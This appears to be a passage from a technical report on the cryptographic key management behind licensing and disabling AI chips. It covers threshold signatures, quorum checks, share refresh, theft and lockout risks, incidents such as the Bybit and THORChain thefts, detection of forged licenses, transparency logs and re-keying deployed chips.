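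ECDSA is harder to split because the signer has to divide by the random number, which no holder may know. The holders can't each divide by their own part of it and add the results, because 1/2 + 1/3 is not 1/(2 + 3). Protocols such as GG18 and GG20 handle this by having the holders exchange encrypted numbers and proofs that nobody has cheated, and much can go wrong in those exchanges.

The alternative is for each holder to have a separate, ordinary key and for the chip to count the signatures. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for approving updates to a chip's rules in this way:

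1. The chip calculates a digest of the update.
2. It goes through the signatures it has received and skips any from a signer who is not on its list.
3. It skips any signer it has already counted.
4. It checks the signature against that signer's public key and, if it is valid, counts the signer.
5. It accepts the update as soon as it has counted *k* signers.

The same loop could check licenses. It counts names rather than keys, so if one public key were listed under two names, its owner could vote twice.

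Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* presents a working quorum check for firmware updates on a small general-purpose microcontroller, so the check doesn't need powerful hardware. However, the quorum only controls which firmware is installed, and the microcontroller can't stop approved firmware from overwriting the stored keys. On today's AI chips, anyone with the maker's firmware-signing key could sign firmware that removes the check.

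### Chip area, records and changes of holder

A chip that receives a threshold signature needs no extra circuitry. If the chip instead counts separate signatures itself, it can check them one at a time with the same circuit, but it has to store every holder's public key. An ECDSA public key takes 512 bits, so four more keys would add about 2,000 transistors to each of Petrie's 40,000-transistor security blocks. Across 10,000 blocks, this adds up to about 0.03 percent of an H100-sized chip. Post-quantum keys are much larger, and five ML-DSA-87 keys in every block would take up about 1.3 percent of the chip, more than twice the area of the whole ECDSA design.

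| | Key rebuilt from shares | Threshold signature | Several signatures counted by the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a whole key exist? | Yes, at every use | No, if the holders created it together | Each holder has a whole key worth one vote |
| Extra chip area | None | None | Tiny for ECDSA, about 1% for ML-DSA-87 |
| Does the result show who signed? | No | Usually not | Yes |
| What happens when a holder leaves? | The others make new shares | The others make new shares | The chip needs a new list |
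| What can one bad holder do? | Supply a false share | In many schemes, interrupt signing | Withhold one vote |

Separate signatures leave a better record than a threshold signature, which normally looks the same whichever holders took part. If a forged license turned up, investigators could see whose keys had signed it. Petrie and Aarne add that proving a holder did not sign something is much harder and would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device containing that holder's key.

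Threshold signatures make it easier to change holders. The current holders can give new shares of the same key to a different group, and the chips need no update because the public key stays the same. This suits Petrie's hardwired design. But if three former holders in a 3-of-5 group kept their old shares, they could still sign together. Nobody can prove that a former holder has deleted every copy of a share.

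A chip that keeps a list of signers can drop a former holder's key if the list is stored in memory that an update can change. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the most important updates might need a larger majority. Davidad, in *flexHEG*, a talk on this type of hardware, wants "a quorum to change the quorum". He also suggests that authorities might update a chip's rules as often as every ten minutes. People could hardly review 144 updates a day carefully, so most of the quorum would be machines.

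A regulator could combine the two methods. Each of five countries could have one vote that the chip counts, and could split its own key among several offices. Staff changes within a country would then not affect the chips.

### Making and refreshing a key that nobody has seen

In the example with the secret 11, whoever drew the line knew the secret. Distributed key generation removes that person. Each holder draws a line of their own and sends every other holder its height at that holder's position. The holders then add up what they have received, as in this example:

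| | Holder 1 gets | Holder 2 gets | Holder 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 1's line, 3 + 2*x* | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| From holder 2's line, 5 + 4*x* | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| From holder 3's line, 3 + *x* | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Total modulo 17 | 1 | 8 | 15 |

The totals are the same shares as before, and the secret is still 3 + 5 + 3 = 11, but each holder knows only one of those three numbers. Each holder multiplies their own number by the point *G* and publishes the result, and anyone can add the results to get the public key.

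A dishonest holder could send out heights from a parabola instead of a line. If holder 1 used 3 + 2*x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>, the shares would become 2, 12 and 7, and holders 1 and 2 would calculate a secret of 9 instead of 11. Any signature they made together would be invalid, because using the key would require all three holders. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) reports this weakness in several implementations of FROST, GG18, GG20 and another protocol. The firm found it while reviewing the code of its client Chainflip.

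This trick could be disastrous for a hardwired key if nobody noticed it until the chips had been made. Before fixing a 3-of-5 key in silicon, the holders should make a test signature with each of the ten possible groups of three.

Holders can also refresh their shares without changing the key. They repeat the procedure with lines that all start at zero, then add the results to their old shares. If the new lines add up to 4*x*, the shares 1, 8 and 15 become 5, 16 and 10, and the secret is still 11. A thief who stole holder 1's share before the refresh and holder 2's share after it would have 1 and 16, which give 3 instead of 11. To obtain the key, the thief has to steal enough shares between one refresh and the next.

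The benefit of refreshing shares adds up over the life of a chip. Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance of having a share stolen in any year, independently of the others. Over five years, thieves would have an 8 percent chance of collecting three of five shares if the holders never refreshed them, 0.6 percent if they refreshed them every year, and 0.04 percent if they refreshed them every quarter. These figures assume that the thief gets in once and leaves. An intruder who stayed on a holder's machine would receive the new share too.

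Refreshing shares can also lock out the owners. If some holders switch to new shares while others keep the old ones, they can't combine their shares to sign, for the same reason that a thief can't combine stolen old shares with new ones. Holders should keep their old shares until a test signature with the new ones succeeds.

Shoup (2025) offers a simple scheme for dealing out shares of a key, suited to groups of up to about 13 holders who generate or redistribute a key only occasionally. The holders of a governance key would fit that description.

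### Theft against lockout

A thief needs *k* of the *n* shares, while the owners are locked out once they have lost *n* − *k* + 1. Raising *k* therefore makes theft harder but lockout more likely. For illustration, the table uses a 5 percent chance that each share is stolen in a year and a 5 percent chance that it is lost, with all of these events independent.

| Shares needed | Chance that the key is stolen | Chance that the owners are locked out |
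|---|---|---|
| A single key | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |

For 3-of-5, the chance of theft is the chance that thieves get exactly three, exactly four or all five shares:

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0012

The 5-of-5 arrangement almost eliminates theft, but losing any one share locks everyone out. If each share independently has a 5 percent chance of being lost, the probability of a lockout is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23 percent.

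The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, made this mistake in 2025. Decrypting the results of its online election required the keys of all three trustees, and one of them lost his. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) quotes the association's statement that it was "technically impossible" to obtain the result. The association decided to rerun the election so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the results.

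A regulator can't replace the key on chips with a hardwired trust anchor, so it might accept a higher risk of theft in return for a much lower risk of lockout, as the 3-of-7 rule does. If the chips can accept a new key, lockout matters less and 3-of-5 looks better.

### A flaw that every holder shares

The low risks in the table depend on the holders failing independently. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance each year that an attacker exploits a flaw present at every holder. The risk of theft under 3-of-5 then rises from 0.12 percent to 1.1 percent, and the shared flaw accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Moving to 5-of-9 would lower the risk only to 1.0 percent, whereas keeping 3-of-5 and halving the chance of such an attack would lower it to 0.6 percent.

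Threshold ECDSA has had several flaws of this kind. Fireblocks' *Vulnerability Report* (May 2023) disclosed one in the written specifications of GG18 and GG20. Each participant supplies a large number used to encrypt the values they exchange. This number should be the product of exactly two large primes, but the specifications didn't tell the other participants to check, so a participant who supplied a badly formed number could extract the key. Fireblocks, which makes software for holding digital assets, advised treating all products that followed the specifications as vulnerable. Five holders using products from five different suppliers could therefore all have had the same flaw.

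The security company Verichains began a survey of threshold software in October 2022. By November, the company had found new ways to extract keys from most of the GG18 and GG20 implementations it examined, and from most of those for the newer CGGMP21 protocol. Several security audits had missed the problems. *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacks.

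*Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading Wallets* (2023), a talk at a NIST workshop, described how to extract a key from software for a two-party protocol over 256 signatures. Someone who approves one payment a day would take more than eight months to make that many, but a licensing service signing 23,000 times a second would take about 11 milliseconds.

On May 15, 2026, an attacker used a flaw in threshold signing to steal from THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies. THORChain's independent operators jointly control vaults of funds using the GG20 threshold signing protocol. According to THORChain's first report, the attacker had joined as an operator two days earlier and drained about $10.7 million from one of the five vaults. The security firm QuillAudits explains that the attacker took part in routine signing and used the material it leaked to rebuild the vault's whole private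 key. The network's GG20 software was about three years behind on security releases, although this class of flaw had been public since 2023.

Peterson (2026) notes in *One bad node* that the network had more than 100 operators and stopped outgoing payments within eight minutes. This did not save the vault, because one participant was enough to exploit the flaw. According to THORChain's second report, the attacker combined three small weaknesses, and funds on blockchains with a different signature scheme were never exposed.

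A chip that counts separate signatures avoids this type of flaw, because the holders don't compute anything together. Each can use an ordinary HSM and a well-tested algorithm. The chip's counting code is still shared, but it is short enough to inspect closely.

### No US standard yet

NIST has no standard for threshold signatures. It lists only reports and a bulletin among its publications on the subject, and its notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been a draft since 2022. In January 2026 it issued its first formal call for threshold schemes, asking for detailed specifications, open-source code and performance tests. Threshold versions of signature schemes that NIST has already standardized must produce signatures that pass the standard verification check, so a chip with a standard verification circuit could accept them.

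Each team has to present a preview before submitting a scheme. By mid-October 2026, NIST had held three rounds of previews, with 60 written previews in total. These covered FROST, several versions of threshold ECDSA and at least three versions of threshold ML-DSA. Brandão and Peralta's original timetable called for complete submissions by October 19, 2026, and a first NIST report in about 2027. In late November NIST still hadn't confirmed the submission deadlines, so the report may be late too.

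The call requires teams to prove that a limited number of malicious participants can't steal the key or forge signatures, but it accepts schemes that a malicious participant can interrupt. This is reasonable for many uses, since the other participants can exclude the culprit and try again, but it is riskier for chips that stop when their licenses run out. A regulator should choose a scheme that identifies the participant who caused the failure, a property Brandão and Peralta consider particularly useful.

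NIST also plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature schemes, including ECDSA, by 2035. A regulator that wants several key holders and post-quantum signatures today could have the chip count ordinary ML-DSA signatures instead of waiting for a threshold version. This would require the extra chip area described above.

### How Bybit's signers approved a theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest such theft recorded up to then. They didn't steal a key or break a signature scheme. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required three signatures. The signers used a website called Safe{Wallet} to review and approve payments. A North Korean group known as Lazarus broke into the computer of one of the site's developers and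 added code that worked as follows:

1. It behaved normally unless the visitor was one of Bybit's signers.
2. When such a signer approved a routine transfer, it saved a copy of the genuine request.
3. It then sent a different request to the device holding the signer's key.
4. Once the device had signed, the code put the genuine request back on the website, so the next signer apparently saw nothing unusual.

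The signing devices were separate from the website and could have exposed the fraud. But the request was hard to read even on devices that displayed it in full. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers approved it without checking the contents carefully, and Communications of the ACM gives the same account. All the signatures were genuine, so the wallet accepted them. Check Point Research points out that requiring several signatures guarantees little if an attacker can manipulate what the signers see.

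The false request replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the thieves, who could then withdraw everything without asking the signers again. Attackers could trick a quorum in the same way into approving the kind of malicious rule update discussed earlier, which would lock the approvers out of their own chips.

### Keeping the holders different

The holders therefore need different equipment as well as separate shares. The following table again assumes that each of five holders has a 5 percent chance of theft and that any three can sign. Each security product they use also has its own 1 percent yearly chance of a flaw that exposes every holder using it.

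| Products used by the five holders | Yearly chance that the key is stolen |
|---|---|
| One product for all five | 1.1% |
| Two products, used by three and two holders | 1.3% |
| Three products, used by two, two and one | 0.4% |
| Five different products | 0.2% |

Adding a second product makes the result slightly worse, because a flaw in the product used by three holders is still enough for theft, and the other product adds its own risk. No product should be used by *k* or more holders. The same applies to cloud providers, maintenance contractors and anything else that could expose several holders at once.

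With a threshold signature, holders who use different products still follow one protocol and sign for one public key, so a flaw in the protocol or the underlying mathematics would defeat them all. With separate keys, each holder could use a different algorithm, such as ECDSA, ML-DSA or a hash-based scheme, and an attacker who broke one algorithm would gain only the votes that depended on it. The chip would need a circuit to check each algorithm's signatures, and these circuits are easier to fit into one security processor than into thousands of blocks.

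Bybit's signers all relied on one website to see what they were signing, so using different hardware and software would not have prevented the theft. Holders of a firmware-signing key can avoid this shared dependence by each building the firmware from its source code on their own machine. If the build process always gives the same result, their digests should match, and a holder whose digest differs should refuse to sign. The holders also have to read the source code, because if it contains a backdoor, all five builds will contain it and the digests will still match.

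Each holder's HSM could check license requests against that holder's own list of permitted chips. If the lists were all copies of one database, they would repeat its errors, so one holder might check new entries against the chip maker's sales records and another against customs data. Rivas and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for wallets, an internal service that checks every transaction against preset rules.

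Threshold signatures don't work as a safeguard if the people who hold the key shares treat approval as a formality. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) observe that people who hold shares of an election key rarely clearly understand their responsibilities. A regulator could test its own holders by occasionally sending them a request they should refuse.

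## How would anyone notice that a key had been stolen?

A regulator would most likely learn of a stolen licensing key when a forged license turned up, because copying the key doesn't affect the original or disrupt the signing service. The thief's customers can also run their chips without ever contacting the regulator. A stolen disablement key is even harder to notice, because a thief could test it on their own chip and then keep it for years without leaving any further trace. Nobody has tried to detect forged licenses on AI chips, so the methods below are based on published designs, calculation, and experience with websites and login systems.

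### Signs inside the signing organization

An HSM's log lists the signatures the device has made. A regulator can compare the log with approved applications to catch an intruder or insider who makes the HSM sign extra licenses. Many HSMs also record events that may come just before a theft, such as someone backing up the key or adding an administrator. But the log can't include anything a thief signs elsewhere with a copy of the key. The log should go straight to a machine that the licensing staff can't alter, since DigiNotar's intruder controlled the servers that held the company's logs.

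Misuse of a key is easier to spot in the log when the key is rarely used. A service that signs 12 licenses a second adds about a million entries a day, so software has to check them. A disablement key that officials never use should produce no entries, so even one is cause for alarm.

Decoy credentials are logins or key files that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A decoy login to the licensing server can raise an alarm the moment someone tries it. A decoy signing key is less useful because an offline chip would reject a license signed with it but wouldn't report the attempt. An insider who knows which credentials are decoys can avoid them.

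### Matching licenses to working chips

Login systems that accept signed tokens have a similar problem. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) describes intruders who stole signing keys and could then impersonate any user, and it advises organizations to monitor token use. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials*, an entry in a widely used catalog of attack techniques, suggests looking for tokens that have a valid signature but no record of the login that should have come before them.

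For chips, the equivalent is a valid license that the regulator has no record of issuing. Petrie suggests that regulators require attestation reports of used licenses before issuing more. He proposes this to prevent hoarding, but the reports would also expose some forgeries. If the regulator's latest license for a chip was number 40 and the chip reports having used number 45, someone else has signed a license for it. Two different licenses with the same number for the same chip would also point to a second signer. A lawful owner might notice first, because a chip that had used a forged license with a higher number would reject the next genuine one.

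A regulator could also add a short code to each license, calculated from a second secret key. Chips would ignore the code, but a thief with only the licensing key couldn't produce it. The regulator could then recognize a forged license it obtained, even if an intruder had destroyed its records.

The main weakness of all these checks is that smugglers have no reason to send reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that chips sign certificates describing how they produced their results, and suggests that secure boot might stop an owner from deleting or omitting them. The owner could still refuse to hand over the certificates. If the chip is registered, that failure to report is a reason to investigate. Broken chips stop reporting too, so Aarne and Petrie want owners to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for instance by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction.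 An owner who had extracted an attestation key could send false reports.

### Looking for chips that should be dark

Inspectors can examine the chips. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip keeps a tamper-resistant record of the licenses it has used, and a license number higher than any the regulator has issued would be strong evidence of forgery. The main nonce design keeps no such record, so inspectors would have to find a forged license on the owner's servers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips log when they are switched on and off, and that owners explain any time off, because someone might have tampered with the chip then. The log could also show that a chip was on at times no license covered.

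Suppose 1,000 registered chips have run on forged licenses. If inspectors check one registered chip in a thousand at random, they have a 63 percent chance of checking at least one of those 1,000. Repeating this every quarter raises the chance to 98 percent over a year. Aarne and Petrie use the same calculation for compromised devices leaving a factory. But most buyers of forged licenses would use them on smuggled chips, which inspectors can't select because they don't know where the chips are.

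Electricity use can reveal activity at a known site. If the regulator has refused to renew licenses for 5,000 H100s, a steady load of about 6 megawatts at the site is suspicious. The load doesn't prove that anyone has stolen a key, because the owner may have installed other computers or physically bypassed the license check.

Finding unknown sites is harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling equipment makes large data centers visible from space. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can usually find a site with about 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, unless someone has deliberately hidden it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. They cite software that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in a sample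 of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips and train one model across many of them. The 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch's median estimate would fill 93 such clusters. Ansari says no published study measures how often power monitoring would misidentify other computing as AI training.

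People may be a better source of information about small sites. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for front companies, converted industrial buildings and AI researchers whose behavior suddenly changes. An agency might also buy a forged license undercover, which would give the regulator a sample to check. Prices could provide an earlier hint, because a smuggled chip that can't get licenses should sell for very little. If buyers start paying full price, they have probably found a way to run it. Intelligence agencies might also discover that a disablement key has been stolen before anyone uses it, which inspections and power monitoring can't do.

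### A public log of licenses

The DigiNotar attack helped motivate Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, explains that the logs let people notice false certificates that name them, but don't prevent those certificates from being issued. The same method could record "any form of binary data". Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that many browsers accept a certificate only with signed evidence that it has been submitted to at least two logs.

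For chip licenses, an operator independent of the regulator could keep the log as a hash tree with one license at each leaf, and sign the top digest whenever the tree grew. A chip would then make these checks:

1. It checks the license as before, including the regulator's signature.
2. It recalculates the tree's top digest from the license and the neighboring digests that come with it.
3. It checks the log operator's signature on that top digest against a second trust anchor.

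To pass the last check, a thief who has only the licensing key must either steal the log's key as well or submit the forged license to the log, where the regulator's software would find an entry that matches no approved application.

A tree with 30 levels has room for 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, licenses. The chip needs one 32-byte digest for each level, so each proof takes only 960 bytes. A million chips with 6.6-day licenses would take more than 18 years to fill the tree, and doubling the tree's capacity would add only 32 bytes to each proof.

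The log exposes forged licenses but doesn't stop chips from using them. A thief could submit years' worth of numbered licenses in one day, and chips could keep using them after the regulator had found the entries. The log operator could refuse licenses for unapproved chips, but it would then be acting as a second signer and would have to check applications itself.

A log works better for stop orders and firmware, because a regulator or chip maker signs so few of them that an unexpected entry would stand out. If the delay on stop orders discussed earlier began only once a chip had proof that the order had been logged, the chip's owner could learn of a forged order in time to disconnect the chip.

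#### Split views and stolen log keys

A dishonest log operator, or a thief with the log's key, could show chips one tree and the public another, which is known as a split view. An offline chip can't compare its view with anyone else's. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem outside their design. A thief could easily make a private tree for every forgery, because in a tree with only one license, the top digest is that license's digest and the proof is empty. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), which models such logs mathematically, therefore treats each proof as a statement about one view that the log has presented.

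The usual defense is to require signatures from independent witnesses. Before signing a new top digest, each witness asks for a consistency proof, which shows that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. For a billion licenses, the proof needs at most 31 digests. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) notes that a top digest alone doesn't prevent split views, but that requiring a group of witnesses does, unless they collude. If chips required three of five witnesses to sign, a thief would need three more keys.

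The chip could make all these checks offline. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for messages between AI agents, in which the recipient checks inclusion proofs and signed top digests without contacting the log.

A log's signing key can be stolen too. In May 2020, an intruder broke into the system managing one of the certificate logs run by DigiCert, an American certificate authority. DigiCert's Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, wrote that the intruder had been running other programs and didn't seem to realize that the log's signing key was within reach. But DigiCert couldn't prove that the intruder hadn't taken the key, so it treated the key as stolen. Rowley recommended distrusting everything the log had signed after its last known good top digest. Chrome's rules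 allowed for such a failure by requiring evidence from more than one log. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explains that Chrome requires this because it can't distinguish a log's accidental misbehavior from intentional misbehavior.

#### Privacy, chip area and someone to read the log

A public list of device IDs and dates would let competitors and foreign governments see how many chips each company runs and when. O'Gara and colleagues list chip owners' privacy as an open challenge for governance hardware. The log could instead contain only a digest of each license, with a random number added so that outsiders can't test guesses about the license. The regulator could still recognize its own entries, but outsiders would have to rely on the regulator, or on an auditor with the full list, to notice a forgery.

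The firmware design needs only more code to do the check. Petrie's 2025 design would need a hash circuit in each security block, but the same circuit could handle both this check and the nonce tree described earlier. The regulator would need that tree anyway, because logging a separate license for every block would add two billion entries a day. With one entry per chip, each block would check ten digests for its nonce and 30 for the log, a total of 1,280 bytes.

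A log also only helps if someone checks it properly. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service without permission. They appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare, which sells log monitoring, didn't respond until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, and its staff mishandled the first two reports. A regulator would have an easier task, because its software could compare every entry with a single list of approved licenses. Cloudflare was also lucky that Fina logged the certificates, since most software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require it. To make sure that licenses are logged, a chip would have to reject any that came without proof of logging.

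### False alarms

Fina attributed the certificates to an internal test in which someone had entered the wrong address. The signatures were valid but unauthorized, even though nobody had stolen a key. A licensing service could make the same mistake, or lose genuine records when it restored a database from a backup. A million chips with 6.6-day licenses would use about 55 million licenses a year. If one record in a million were wrong, the regulator would have about 55 apparent forgeries to investigate every year.

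Even a good alarm will often be wrong if theft is rare. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of theft in a given year, the alarm goes off in 90 percent of years with a theft, and it also goes off in 5 percent of years without one. The probability that an alarm means theft is then

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

A second, independent alarm with the same error rates would raise this to 77 percent. The alarms would not be independent if, for example, a single database error had set off both.

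An enemy could also cause a false alarm on purpose by using a decoy login or feeding a false story to an informant. Asking someone who claims to have stolen the key to sign a random number would expose a bluff, but a correct signature wouldn't show whether they had a copy of the key or only access to the hardware security module (HSM).

Identifying the thief is harder than detecting a forgery. A forged license shows which key signed it, but not who stole the key, and Microsoft couldn't establish how its own key was taken. Missing chips are even weaker evidence, since they may turn up later, as most of Megaspeed's apparently did. A mistaken accusation could damage an agreement that depends on mutual trust, so a government should have separate evidence of who stole the key before accusing anyone.

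### Which evidence should trigger which response?

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should trigger a response to a violation. For a suspected key theft, the most useful test is whether the regulator's own HSM made the suspicious signature. If it did, cutting off the intruder's access may be enough. If it didn't, and the HSM logs are intact, someone has a copy of the key or can forge signatures without one.

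| Evidence | Likely explanations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One license missing from the issuing records | Clerical error, software fault or forgery | Check backups and the HSM log; lawful owners keep running |
| Someone uses a decoy login | Intruder or curious employee | Disconnect the licensing server, preserve its logs and supply owners from a reserve |
| Unapproved license that appears in the HSM log | Someone misused the HSM | Cut off access, list the chips involved and check the HSM for tampering |
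| Valid license that no HSM made | Copied key or broken signature scheme | Start re-keying |
| An intruder could have read the key, but nobody knows whether they did | Either | Treat the key as stolen, as DigiCert did |
| Valid stop order that no official approved | Stolen disablement key or misused HSM | Tell owners to block stop orders at once, then investigate |
| Heavy power use at a site that should be dark | Other computers, physical bypass or forged licenses | Inspect the site and look for license files |
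| Intelligence report with no forged license | Theft, error or deception | Seek a sample license and prepare to re-key, but accuse nobody |

How much evidence of theft is needed to justify re-keying also depends on what re-keying costs. If re-keying costs *C* and leaving a stolen key in use would cost *H*, re-keying is worthwhile when the probability of theft is greater than *C*/*H*. If re-keying costs $50 million and prevents $1 billion of harm, that threshold is 5 percent, so the single alarm that puts the probability of theft at 15 percent would justify it. If re-keying meant replacing a million chips for $31 billion, it would cost more than the harm it prevents, even if theft were certain.

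Acting on a secret report can reveal its source, as when President Reagan's remarks about the Libyan messages nearly exposed Crypto AG. A regulator that replaces its keys regularly could replace a suspect key early and call the change routine, without exposing an informant or accusing another government.

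## How can a deployed fleet be given new keys?

A regulator can give deployed chips new keys only if the designers allowed for it and the chips' owners install the update. Owners who depend on forged licenses have a strong reason to refuse. Rotation is the planned replacement of a key before any sign of theft, while re-keying makes deployed chips stop trusting a compromised key and trust a new one. Nobody is known to have done either with AI licensing keys, so the evidence from real fleets comes from the internet's root key, Windows PCs and a phone operating system.

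### Where a chip can keep its trust anchor

Petrie's 2025 design hardwires public keys into the chip, so they can't be changed. He prefers this to antifuses, one-time switches that the factory sets after making the chip, because someone could set them incorrectly. To introduce a new key, the manufacturer needs a new mask for at least one layer of the chip, and only chips made afterward will have the new key.

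One-time fuses are slightly more flexible. Each bit can change only once, in one direction, so nobody can write a new key over an old one. But a designer can include slots for several keys, each with a fuse that can cancel it. Some microcontrollers already have three or four such slots. An attacker who can burn fuses, however, could corrupt a stored key and leave the chip unable to accept any signatures.

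A trust anchor in firmware is the easiest to replace, because an ordinary update can contain a new one. However, the chip then needs another key to decide which updates to accept. In Petrie's 2024 design, this is the chip maker's firmware-signing key, which needs a trust anchor of its own. However many layers are added, the top key is either fixed or its holder can replace it, in which case a thief with a copy can replace it too.

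| Location of trust anchor | Can an attacker replace it? | Can its owner repair it after a theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwired in the chip | No, short of editing the circuit | No, except by switching to a spare hardwired key |
| One-time fuses | Only if empty slots stay open, though fuse damage could disable the chip | Yes, until the slots run out |
| Firmware | Yes, with the firmware-signing key | Yes, if owners install the update |

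### Re-keying step by step

Suppose someone has copied the licensing key in the firmware design. The regulator needs a recovery key, one that the chips already trust to approve a new trust anchor. The firmware-signing key can do this job. Re-keying might then go as follows:

1. The regulator freezes approvals for new chips and notes the last genuine license ID for each existing one. It keeps renewing licenses for approved chips, because a complete freeze would stop lawful owners without hindering a thief who has a copy of the key.
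2. Officials create a new licensing key on equipment the intruder could not have reached, and activate the recovery key.
3. They use the recovery key to sign firmware containing the new public key, after engineers have tested it on every model of chip.
4. Connected owners download the firmware. Couriers take it to isolated sites. Each chip also needs a license signed with the new key, because restarting erases its old allowance.
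5. When the chip has started and accepted the new license, the owner raises its rollback counter. Firmware that trusts the stolen key will no longer load.
6. The chip signs an attestation report that includes its firmware version and counter, and the regulator checks it.
7. The regulator investigates chips that haven't reported. After a deadline, it stops signing with the old key and destroys every copy it has.

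Raising the counter too early could turn a faulty update into a permanent failure. Windows Central's *A recent HP laptop BIOS bug is leaving high-end Windows 11 PCs* describes a firmware release that trapped computers in a recovery loop. Some users reported escaping it by going back to an earlier version, which a chip that had already raised its counter couldn't do.

The last two steps are slower at isolated sites. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending licenses to a site through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so that no data can leave the same way. The diodes could also deliver an update, but attestation reports would have to come out by another route, such as a courier. At a very secretive site, the regulator might have to send an inspector to read the reports.

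Even a successful update campaign can leave many chips unaccounted for. If 99 percent of a million chips confirm the update, the remaining 10,000 equal the size of the unauthorized fleet that Petrie's 2025 design is meant to prevent. Some will be broken or in storage. A regulator with a registry can look for the unconfirmed chips, but smuggled chips may not be at their registered addresses.

### How three real fleets changed their keys

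Resolvers, the computers that look up internet addresses, store the public half of the DNS root key if they check signatures. ICANN began using the first root key in 2010 and planned to replace it in October 2017, but it had no reliable way to tell which resolvers were ready. CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) explains that the standard for resolvers to report which keys they trusted appeared only in April 2017. ICANN postponed the change partly because the available data suggested that a small percentage of resolvers hadn't updated automatically, according to CircleID's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019).

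ICANN made the change a year later, on October 11, 2018. APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) quotes ICANN as saying it had heard of only two internet providers with outages the change might have caused. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*, an independent study, records that ICANN considered the change "an overwhelming success". But APNIC also found that two sources of data about resolvers pointed to very different outcomes. A regulator with a list of chips and a signed report from each could see the results of a key change much more clearly, at least for chips whose owners cooperate.

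The second change followed in October 2026. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* sets a goal of replacing the key every three years, although each of the first two keys was used for about eight. IANA published the latest key in January 2025, 21 months before using it, so that it could switch early in an emergency. The old key is no longer used for signing, but ICANN won't revoke it until January 11, 2027, according to JPRS.

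DNS resolvers that update automatically trust a new root key only after they have seen it, signed by the current key, for a set period, which was 30 days for the latest key. If a thief used a stolen root key to introduce another key, the wait would give ICANN time to notice and respond. A waiting period would not protect a smuggled chip in this way, because the chip's owner controls which messages reach it.

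Microsoft had more difficulty replacing its Secure Boot certificates, which contain the public keys PCs use to check startup software. Each PC keeps a list of trusted signers and a list of revoked ones, and a higher key authorizes changes to both. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, all Windows devices had carried the same set of Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot support began. Those certificates, from 2011, expired in stages between June 24 and October 19, 2026.

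Microsoft had prepared replacement certificates dated 2023. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) says that many PCs built since 2024, and almost all those shipped in 2025, already contained them. For older PCs, Microsoft sent them out in stages, starting with models on which it was confident they would work. According to Microsoft's rollout log (2026), the first group of these "High Confidence" devices dates from January 13, 2026, about five months before the first certificate expired.

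The vast majority of PCs installed the new certificates automatically, according to Microsoft (2026), but some could not. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) collected complaints from a support session on July 15:

- An administrator with more than 7,000 HP laptops found in testing that forcing the update made machines demand the recovery key for their encrypted disks.
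- Another had about 700 HP laptops that accepted the new startup certificates but not the higher key that authorizes later changes.
- A user said HP had dropped some older models from its supported list because their memory had no room for the new certificates.

These were complaints to a help session, so they don't show how common the failures were.

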